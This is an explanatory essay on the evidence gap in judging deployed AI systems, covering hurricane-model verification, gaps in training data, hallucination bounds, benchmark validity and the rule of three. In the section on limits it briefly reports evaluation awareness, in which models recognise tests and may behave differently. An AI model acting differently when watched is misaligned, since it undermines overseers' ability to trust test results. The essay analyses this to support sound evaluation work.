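# Why it is hard to assess the benefits and harms of AI systems in use

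## What it takes to judge an AI system in use

People ask AI systems for medical advice, legal letters, computer code and companionship, while employers, hospitals and weather services build them into their work. Judging such a system means finding out what good and harm result from its use, which takes more than testing what it can do in a laboratory. The evidence is plentiful for a few uses but thin for most of what people do with chatbots, in large part for reasons that have little to do with how good the technology is.

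Hurricane forecasting is a well-documented use of AI. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center, which issues the official American storm forecasts, began to use a model from Google DeepMind. A hurricane forecast says where a storm will be at a given time, so forecasters can measure the error once satellites and aircraft show where the storm actually is. So by 10 September 2026 the meteorologist Michael Lowry could already report results for that season in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths better than any other publicly available model, and better than the Center's own forecasters by as much as 30% at five days ahead. Hurricane Isaias followed a month later. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP news agency story published by eNCA, reported that the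 model had identified Isaias as a possible cyclone a full week before it formed. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reported that conventional models at first sent the storm towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle. Isaias came ashore there, near Destin.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their chest pain can wait until Monday. Usually nobody records what happens after the person goes to hospital or decides to wait. The company has the conversation but doesn't know the outcome, and a doctor who later sees the outcome may never learn that the patient consulted a chatbot. Outside researchers tend to have neither piece of information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that limited access to real conversations holds back independent study of how chatbots affect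 their users (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### The four parts of a claim

A claim that an AI system does good or harm needs an outcome, a comparison, a population of uses and a period of time. The scoring rules in the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* specify all four for storm forecasts. The outcome is the distance between the storm centre's forecast position and its actual position, which the Center works out after the storm from all the available data. The comparison is usually with a deliberately simple model run on the same storms, which shows how hard they were to forecast. The population is every official forecast for a storm that was a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the hour it predicted. The period is the season, and the Center makes its formal assessment when the season ends.

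Changing any one of the four can change the verdict. In 2025 a European AI weather model did about as well as DeepMind's at predicting storms' paths, but Local 10 reported that it predicted their strength worse than a simple average of past storms would have. DeepMind's model was far ahead on paths in 2026 but only matched the official forecasts on strength. Average error also doesn't show how much a forecast changes from one run to the next. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's forecasts had smaller errors overall but swung between runs, while the official forecast moved gradually east. Officials who must decide whether to evacuate a coast have good reason to care about that difference.

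An accurate forecast is useful only if people act on it. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, the economists Molina and Rudik (2024) studied hurricanes that struck the United States between 2005 and 2022. They estimated that improvements in forecasting since 2007 had cut the total cost of a hurricane by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. Their data end before DeepMind's model entered service, so its value in money and lives has to be estimated separately. This can be done because the forecasts, the storms and the damage are all on record.

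Claims about chatbots often lack one of the four parts. Bengio and colleagues cite company data showing that around 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. That figure has a rough outcome, a population and a period. It has no comparison, because nobody knows how many of the same people would have shown such signs in a week without ChatGPT. The figure is therefore consistent with ChatGPT making people ill, helping them, or being used by many people who were already ill.

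A count of failures is even less informative without the total amount of use, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Ten reports of dangerous advice would be alarming after a thousand conversations but might be remarkably few after a billion.

### From training data to a product in use

Most chatbots run on a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers make one. They first collect text from across the internet and filter it, removing duplicates and some harmful material. In the next stage, pre-training, a computer program feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) with the actual one, and adjusts the model's weights to make the right word slightly more probable. The weights are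 billions or trillions of numbers that set how strongly the parts of the model act on one another. Repeating this process over an immense body of text takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whatever facts and rules of grammar the model learns come from these adjustments, not from anyone writing them in.

A model at this stage can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it on examples of the answers they want, then adjust it further to favour the kinds of output that people rate highly. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answers instead. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In other tests, people try to get the model to give harmful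 answers.

The public uses AI systems, which include more than a model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The company may also add standing instructions and filters that block some requests. It can then offer the system through a website, sell access to other companies that build their own products on it, or publish the model weights for anyone to download. Companies also update their products after release, so a product tested in March may behave differently in June.

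A deployed system is an AI model together with its interface, instructions, safeguards and users, in actual use. The definition includes users because the same model can serve one person well and another badly. For example, a nurse who asks about a rash will mention the fever and the new medicine, but a worried parent may leave out both and get a worse answer. A system's context is the users, language, place, task and surrounding tools involved in its use.

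### Three limits on the evidence

One limit on an AI model is coverage, the share of the knowledge relevant to a task that its training data contains. Coverage varies a great deal. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Someone in Addis Ababa who asks what to bring to a neighbour's holiday meal may well get a wrong answer that is as fluent as a right one. Thin coverage is the most likely explanation for the gap in scores, because most training data comes from Western sources, but a model can also fail to use what its data contained.

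Another limit is that nobody can test a general-purpose system in every context where it will be used. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as shopping or booking with little supervision, may complete an order in testing but fail on a live website because a pop-up advertisement covers the page. Engineers in older fields fill such gaps with theory. For example, they don't need to fly a rocket along every possible path, because they can use physics to predict how it will behave on the untested ones. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) explains that AI has little theory of this kind: the field has advanced mainly through experiments and benchmarks, and the regularities researchers have found usually hold only in settings close to those where they found them. Some models also recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and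 may change how they behave. When it does, good behavior in a test is weak evidence that the model will behave well in use.

The last limit is opacity, the lack of information about a system. Suppose a company uses a program to sort job applications. A rejected applicant sees one decision and cannot tell what the program weighed or how it treated everyone else. Amazon once developed such a program and found in testing that it put women at a disadvantage, a pattern that no single applicant could detect from a rejection letter. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) uses this case to introduce its subject.

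The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates:

- **Deliberate secrecy.** A company or a state conceals how a system works to protect itself or its trade, and sometimes to deceive.
- **Lack of technical literacy.** Reading and writing code is a specialist skill, so a system can be open to inspection and still mean nothing to most of the people it affects.
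- **Scale and complexity.** The system works by mathematics over so many quantities at once that its operation does not translate into the kind of reasons people give and follow.

Secrecy and the difficulty of predicting a model's behavior call for different remedies. COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a fairly simple statistical model that its maker keeps as a trade secret. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access, so an order to disclose it would solve most of the problem. Based on six cases that one person rated, Rost hypothesizes that even full access to the weights and training logs of the most advanced models does not settle how they will behave. Researchers call access to a model's internals white-box access, as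 opposed to black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs.

Cofone and Strandburg think that people exaggerate the importance of technical opacity. A company that cannot explain a single output of its model can still disclose what kind of data went into it, the main design choices, and how often it errs for different groups of people. In their view, secrecy is often a choice that serves the company, and companies' appeals to trade secrets deserve scrutiny. Companies vary enough in how much they disclose that researchers have begun scoring them on it.

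The hurricane model partly supports them. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) says it is an open research question how the model makes such accurate predictions from weather data this coarse, with grid squares 28 kilometres on a side. The developers could still test it on the cyclones of 2023 and 2024, where its three-day forecasts were as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, and they published the code and weights for others to check. Not understanding the model is a fairly small problem for forecasters, because they can keep comparing its forecasts with what storms actually do. A chatbot's advice has no such regular check. Anyone who wants to know whether that advice is sound has to rely much more on what can be learned about the system itself, so secrecy does the most damage there.

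### From a test score to a claim about use

Most judgements of chatbots rest on tests rather than recorded outcomes. One way a test can mislead is by lacking construct validity, which means that it doesn't measure what it is meant to measure. A multiple-choice law examination is meant to measure legal skill, but a model can sometimes pick the right option by a shortcut that wouldn't help a client. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) finds that few benchmarks, if any, have passed a proper check of construct validity. It is therefore hard to validate a new benchmark by comparing it with an established one, which may also be invalid.

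A test can also measure the right thing but lack external validity, meaning that its result does not hold in other contexts. A coding assistant that speeds up students on a short exercise may not speed up engineers working on a large, old program. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to name the people, task, organisation and AI system to which their findings apply, and treats a single study as evidence about one combination of these.

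Together these weaknesses help produce what Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap, meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. One cause they give is that benchmark questions leak into training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Another is that the tasks are narrower and tidier than real work. In one medical setting, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Tests often overstate how useful a system will be, but they can also miss a dangerous capability and so understate the risk. This is one source of the "evidence dilemma" that governments face when they must decide before the facts are known.

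Randomised trials often give better evidence about use. Researchers randomly assign people to use an AI system or go without it, then compare the two groups' outcomes. Because only chance decided who got the system, a difference too large for chance to explain is good evidence of the system's effect, provided that the people without it do not use a chatbot anyway and the company does not change the model during the trial.

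Any such result is uncertain, as is any error rate estimated from a sample. Researchers express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. Intervals here are at the 95% level unless stated otherwise. If a reviewer checks 100 of a chatbot's answers and finds 5 wrong, the interval for its true error rate runs from about 2% to 11%. Finding 50 wrong out of 1,000 narrows it to between about 4% and 6.5%. The interval accounts only for chance in which answers were sampled, so if the reviewer's questions differ from the ones people ask, checking more answers to them will not correct the estimate.

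## Human knowledge that training data leaves out

Knowledge can be missing from a model's training data for several reasons, and the reason largely determines whether anyone can add it. Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot when to plant sorghum on a particular hillside. The best answer may be something only a neighbour knows, or it may appear only in a paper report at the district office, in a database that charges for access, or on a web page in a language in which the developer collected little text. The chatbot will probably answer anyway, and the farmer may have no way to tell that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

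### Kinds of missing knowledge

Much of what people know has never been written down, and some of it cannot be. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such skill tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example of cyclists, who stay upright by steering slightly into each fall, although most cannot state that rule and nobody learns to ride by reading it. Oral traditions would be easier to capture because they are already in words. Communities pass on genealogies, land boundaries and the uses of local plants by speech, but this knowledge reaches training data only if someone records and transcribes it.

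Other knowledge exists on paper but not digitally, such as the registers of a small parish or the field notes of a retired agronomist. Access to a lot of digital text is restricted, including patients' records, companies' maintenance logs and journals that charge for access. Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can rarely tell which restricted collections a model was trained on. People speak about 7,000 languages, but only a small share have much text online, and censorship in some countries further limits what is available. Every model's training data also stops at some date, so unless the model gets newer information from another source, its answers cannot reflect that a medicine was withdrawn last week.

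Developers also leave some knowledge out on purpose. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish for anyone to download. To limit misuse, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The removal lowered the new model's score by 9.5 points, but its other training still raised the score to more than double K3's. One possible reason the removal didn't have a larger effect is that it probably left K3's original training data unchanged, since Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website indicates that K3.1 Pro is K3 with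 much more post-training. Another likely reason is that a model with strong general programming skills can work out much of what the removed texts would have taught it.

### Estimating how much is missing

Statisticians can estimate part of the gap from the data itself, using a method that originated with Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose someone randomly collects N statements of one type, such as people's birthdays, from a single source, and N1 of the facts appear exactly once. The chance that the next statement will give a new fact is then about N1/N.

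If we remove one of the N statements, the rest will lack its fact only if that fact appeared once. N1 is the number of facts that appeared once, so a fraction N1/N of the statements would have been new to someone who had read all the others. The next statement is in much the same position, so its chance of giving a new fact is about N1/N. For example, if 50,000 facts appear once among 1,000,000 statements, about 5% of further statements will give a new fact.

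That 5% is a share of future statements, not of all facts. People rarely state the facts that are still unseen, so there could be many times more of them than facts in the sample. The estimate also holds only if the next statement comes from the same source as the others. We can use a sample of birthdays from the web to estimate how many more birthdays the web holds, but not how many people never had theirs posted. The calculation also leaves out oral tradition, tacit skill and paper documents that were never scanned.

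### The error bound for arbitrary facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to work out how often a calibrated language model must make things up, or hallucinate. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things occur. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Pre-training pushes language models towards calibration because it rewards accurate predictions of the next word.

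The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which nothing else in the data helps to predict. Suppose 5% of the statements about lunches in real text give facts that the training data lacks. About 5% of a calibrated model's statements about lunches will then also be missing from the training data. Nearly all of these will be false, because each person ate one lunch but could have eaten thousands of others, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the true statement from the false ones.

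Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one such fact, that the training data contains no falsehoods, and that false possibilities vastly outnumber true ones. In the simplest version, they also assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This last assumption matters most, because it fails whenever there is a pattern to learn. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can predict next Tuesday's lunch. The assumption of error-free data favours the model, because real training data contains mistakes that it can copy.

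Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to questions and to the reply "I don't know". They assume that each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions, and only one way to write it. For a model trained on N examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

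Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday), and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. If s is 5% and there are a billion examples, the second and third terms subtract about 0.55 and 0.5 percentage points, so a model with no calibration error must get at least 3.9% of such questions wrong. With only a million examples, the third term alone is nearly 12 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can bring its error rate down to about s, so nobody can make the bound much stronger.

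Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion that chatbots will always make things up. Their bound applies to a model that has only been pre-trained. A simple program that answers from a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" would make no such errors, but it would not be well calibrated in the sense the proof requires. Developers can move a model in that direction during post-training. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) shows the trade-off in simulations. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once, but giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved it in some cases while making the model less calibrated. *Innovation* (2026), which restates the original proof, notes that one version of the bound no longer guarantees any hallucination once the training data is large enough relative to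 the number of possible statements it lacks.

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of models' continued guessing to how developers score them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise a model's score. They propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. For example, if a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, answering raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

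The bound also does not cover facts that follow a rule, such as sums, or facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala expected most academic references to appear many times, since a published article is usually listed in several indexes and on its authors' web pages. They concluded that it is not statistically inevitable for a model to invent references. Models still do, and one explanation they offer is that a model has limited room to store what it was trained on.

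### How accuracy falls for rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured the effect of rarity before anyone proved the bound. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), they took trivia questions and, for each one, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts were rough, because only about 60% of a sample of 300 matching documents contained anything useful for answering the question.

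There is good evidence that the models did worse on questions about rare facts because the training data had few relevant documents, rather than because the questions were harder. On a second set of questions, people who could read the background text did best on the ones with few relevant documents, where the models did worst. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text, and retrained a smaller model from scratch. It did much worse on questions that had previously had many relevant documents.

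Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested how well 38 newer models and model variants produce scholarly references, which Kalai and Vempala thought models had no statistical need to invent. They asked each one for ten references on each of 24 topics and used software to check 8,913 of the results against online indexes, giving each a score from 0 to 1 for being real and relevant. One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, so the other four validated it against human reviewers. The service agreed with the reviewers on 94% of ratings and never passed a fabricated reference as real.

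Among 16 models of known size, size explained 42% of the variation in scores, and the number of publications on a topic explained a further 18%. The smallest models recalled almost nothing. One gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same 1971 book with different dates. The largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which had about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which had 32.

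That contrast overstates how much rarity mattered for DeepSeek's model. Across all 24 topics, the correlation between its scores and the number of publications was only 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the model doing well on almost every topic. A topic with 32 publications also has few right answers to find, however good a model's memory is. Smith and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they used publication counts as a stand-in. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by testing models with public training data, and finds the same overall pattern, with accuracy rising the more often the subject of a question appears in that data.

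However, a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks a fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate those a model had not stored from those it had stored but could not recall. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the fact and had it supply the rest. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions in different wordings and in both directions, for instance where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

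The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately. When they could first generate intermediate reasoning, known as thinking, the failures fell to 11–12%. Gemini 3 Pro's storage rates for facts from little-read and widely read pages differed by 5 percentage points, while its recall rates differed by 21. At least for facts on Wikipedia, rarity now mainly makes recall harder for the best models.

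### Languages and local knowledge

AI systems can contain much less knowledge about a region than Wikipedia does. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, mostly from school, professional and licensing examinations. Earlier tests of this kind covered at most 44 languages. The paper separates widely documented facts about a place, such as major historical events, from knowledge found mostly in local sources, such as folk practices, regional dishes and the names of traditional instruments.

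Every model did worse on local knowledge than on widely documented facts, and four commercial models scored an average of 14.5 percentage points lower. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate, fell from 86.4% to 75.2%, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 83.3% to 67.0%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to sort the questions, and it agreed with human annotators on only 76% of a sample. They also ran the GPT models with little thinking, which may have lowered their scores most on rare facts if the pattern Calderon and colleagues found holds here. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

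To test whether the models struggled with the language or lacked the knowledge, Romanou and colleagues asked every question again in English. The commercial models mostly did better in the original language, especially on local knowledge, where Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 75.2% in the original and 63.3% in English. Most of the models with public weights did better in English. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller ones, averaged 34.7% in the original languages and 47.0% in English, while guessing among four options would give 25%. Models missed some *INCLUDE-2.0* questions in both languages, and these were concentrated in particular countries. They are the most likely cases of knowledge that the models lack, though some may also be failures of recall.

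*The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models and found that they were more proficient in English, but nearly all had better access to local knowledge in the local language. Translating a question into English can therefore help a weak model but hurt a strong one. Even the right language is sometimes not enough, because countries that share a language can have different rules. Peru and Spain differ on prescriptions and speed limits, for example, and the fact that a question is in Spanish doesn't show which country's rules apply.

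### Why tests tend to miss the gaps

People who write tests mostly draw on the same sources as people who build training data. Kandpal and colleagues took five large text collections that different groups had assembled separately and counted the documents in each that were relevant to the same trivia questions. The counts were closely correlated between collections, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. Adding another collection from the web therefore mostly adds more text about facts that are already well covered. Most of the trivia questions were about facts that appeared between 100 and 100,000 times in the training data, so a high score on them is little evidence about knowledge that appears twice or never.

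The research on rare facts also misses knowledge that training data leaves out. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions for which they found no relevant documents, since a matching error was the likely cause. Smith and colleagues could check only references that appear in online indexes. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers very probably train on it, which made sense for a study of recall. But the figure of 95–98% is therefore a share of sampled Wikipedia facts, and the share of all human knowledge is surely much lower.

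Translation can hide gaps too. Romanou and colleagues list three multilingual benchmarks, covering between 14 and 42 languages, whose questions centre on knowledge from the United States. A model could do well on all of them in Hindi and still do poorly on questions about India. *INCLUDE-2.0* does better because native speakers and regional associations helped to gather the questions, and about 78% of the material was new and unpublished. Even so, an exam can test only what an examiner has written down. Testing a model on an oral tradition would require someone to record the tradition first, which would begin to close the gap.

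Tests of this kind don't measure how much the gaps matter in use, because that depends on how often people ask about what is missing. A model that cannot name a regional instrument may still serve most of its users well.

### What search and reasoning can supply

A deployed system need not rely on its training data alone. Many chatbots can search the web, and users can add their own documents. A hospital, for example, can connect a chatbot to its treatment guidelines even if the developer never had access to them. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model relevant documents made its accuracy depend much less on how often a fact appeared in training, and Smith and colleagues recommend this approach for the rarest topics. But the search tools that Kandpal and colleagues tested were somewhat worse at finding facts that appeared in few documents. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search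 finds nothing useful, the usual scoring still rewards a guess.

Models can also derive results that no text contains. One example is the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a finite-dimensional space over the complex numbers, every linear transformation maps at least one line through the origin into itself. The problem is whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions, namely whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, that it maps into itself.

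On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a proof that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Its Claude research model had constructed an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how an outside group rebuilt the computer-checked version. The proof passed three separate proof checkers, and the group confirmed that the formal statement matched the original problem.

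The model could find this answer because it follows from definitions and axioms that any large collection of mathematical text contains. No definitions or axioms determine what a stranger had for lunch. Consistent with this distinction, Calderon and colleagues found that, among facts models could not recall at once, thinking recovered 40–65% of those they had stored but no more than about 20% of those they had not. A breakthrough in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that a model can reason, but weak evidence about how many arbitrary facts it knows.

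| Missing knowledge | Can a system look it up? | Can a model derive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit skill | Only descriptions of it | Sometimes, by practising tasks that software can score |
| Oral tradition | Only after someone records it | Rarely, since most names and events follow no rule |
| Paper records | Only after someone scans them | Rarely |
| Closed digital records | Yes, if the owner gives access | Rarely |
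| Knowledge in languages with little text online | Yes, if a page exists and the search finds it | Only what holds everywhere, such as arithmetic |
| Events after the training data ends | Yes, once someone reports them online | No, though it can sometimes forecast them |
| Material removed on purpose | Often, unless safeguards block it | Often, if it is a skill such as finding software flaws |

Many practical questions require several kinds of knowledge. To advise the farmer about sorghum, a chatbot can reason from what it has learned about the crop and look up the rainfall forecast, but it will probably find nothing about how water drains off that hillside. A good adviser would ask the farmer about the drainage, or at least point out that the answer depends on it.

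## How much a test can prove about untested situations

A developer could ask a farming chatbot a thousand questions about sorghum, find no harmful advice in the answers, and still not know what it would tell the next farmer. Statistical methods can exactly answer a narrow version of this problem, in which the test questions are a fair sample of the ones people will ask and the system doesn't change after the test. Even under those conditions, a test that finds no harmful advice proves less than most people expect.

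### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen use. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds on another, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains solves

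(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At a million uses a day, that would mean 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show whether it is. A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the upper limit to about 0.47%. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need three million trials without a failure, which is as many as three days of actual use.

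Whether a 0.3% error rate is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are. It would be fine if the system were misnaming musical instruments, but far too high if it were telling people with chest pain that they can wait for care.

### Driverless cars and flight software

Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the research organisation RAND applied the same equation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

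Perfect driving is the easiest case to prove. The distances grow once the cars have some accidents, as any real fleet will:

| What the test should establish | For deaths | For reported injuries | For reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cars are no worse than human drivers, if they have no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The cars' failure rate to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
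| The cars are safer, if they are in fact 20% safer (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

If the cars were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles of driving to show that they cause fewer deaths. Test-driving before the cars go on sale can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about crashes, which are common, but almost none about deaths. Waymo has since accumulated driverless miles on the scale of the first figure, but largely by carrying passengers.

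The engineers Butler and Finelli made this argument about aircraft software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight-control program whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A program that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of about 114 years.

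One proposed way around this was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version failed on one input in a million, and the failures were independent, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Companies that use one language model to check another probably have the same problem, because both models have usually been trained on much the same text and may miss the same mistakes.

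### When the mix of uses changes

The rule of three applies only if the trials are representative of real use. A system's overall error rate is an average over the contexts in which people use it, weighted by how often each occurs:

overall error rate = (share of context A × error rate in A) + (share of context B × error rate in B) + …

Suppose a medical chatbot gets 1% of answers wrong when clinic staff ask the questions and 20% wrong when patients ask from home. If staff ask 90% of the questions, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. If the clinic then advertises the chatbot to its patients and they start asking half the questions, the rate rises to 10.5%, even though the model hasn't changed and both measurements are correct.

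If the clinic knew the error rate in each context, it could recalculate the overall rate for any mix of contexts, but each context needs its own trials. If only 10 of 1,000 error-free trials came from patients, the error rate for patients could still be as high as 26%. The other 990 trials are evidence about patients only if there is some reason to think the two groups are alike.

The number of contexts also grows quickly with the number of factors that might matter. Ten factors, such as the language, the user's age and the length of the question, with five possible values each, make 9,765,625 combinations. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% in each combination would take about 300 trials without a failure per combination, or nearly three billion in total.

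Software engineers can sometimes avoid testing every combination of factors. If failures never depend on more than two factors at once, a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values. But it is hard to know that no failure depends on three or more. In other kinds of engineering, one test can often cover many untested cases. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes, for example, will also hold 20. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software lacks this continuity. It fails on particular, often obscure combinations of events, rather than when some measurable load gets too high.

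For language models too, success on a hard question doesn't guarantee success on an easier one. Nguyen gives the example of models that can solve research-level mathematics problems but have also answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The example supports the point even if newer models no longer make that particular mistake.

### Models with the same score

Models can also get the same test score after learning different things. A program trained to recognise cows from photographs in which every cow stands on grass could learn the shape of a cow, or it could learn to look for grass. Both versions would get full marks on similar photographs, but only the one that learned the shape would recognise a cow on a beach.

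*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; first circulated in 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition models that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights. All 50 scored very close to 75.9% on the standard test, but their scores diverged on corrupted images. The paper also reports problems of this kind in medical models, for example when photographs of the retina came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

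Two models with equal scores can disagree on many individual cases. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two copies of a language model that are both 60% accurate but make the same prediction only 20% of the time. That is the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy, so it is better read as an illustration than as a typical result. The paper also cites a survey of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed. A study that uses only one seed cannot show how much of its result was due to chance.

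A patient's diagnosis can depend on chance differences in how a model was trained. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examined this problem in 1,500 medical-imaging models, 50 for each combination of dataset and design. The 50 models in each group differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. When two of these models disagree about a scan, neither the data nor the design explains why the hospital has one rather than the other.

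It is less clear how much this affects large language models. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained language models of five sizes with nine new random seeds each and found that some runs were outliers. Their largest model had only 410 million weights, tiny by current standards, and larger models may vary less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained from different seeds first became more similar and then less similar. The larger models later became more similar again, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement was less reliable for rare words than for common ones. If this pattern continues at larger sizes, two training runs of a commercial chatbot might differ little on everyday questions and more on obscure ones, which tests also cover least.

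A developer can measure part of the problem by training several models and seeing where they disagree. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set of models was often enough if they differed in both training data and settings. In one comparison, such a set gave nearly the same estimate of disagreement as a collection of about two million models. Developers can also choose among equally accurate models, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes methods of searching for ones that discriminate less.

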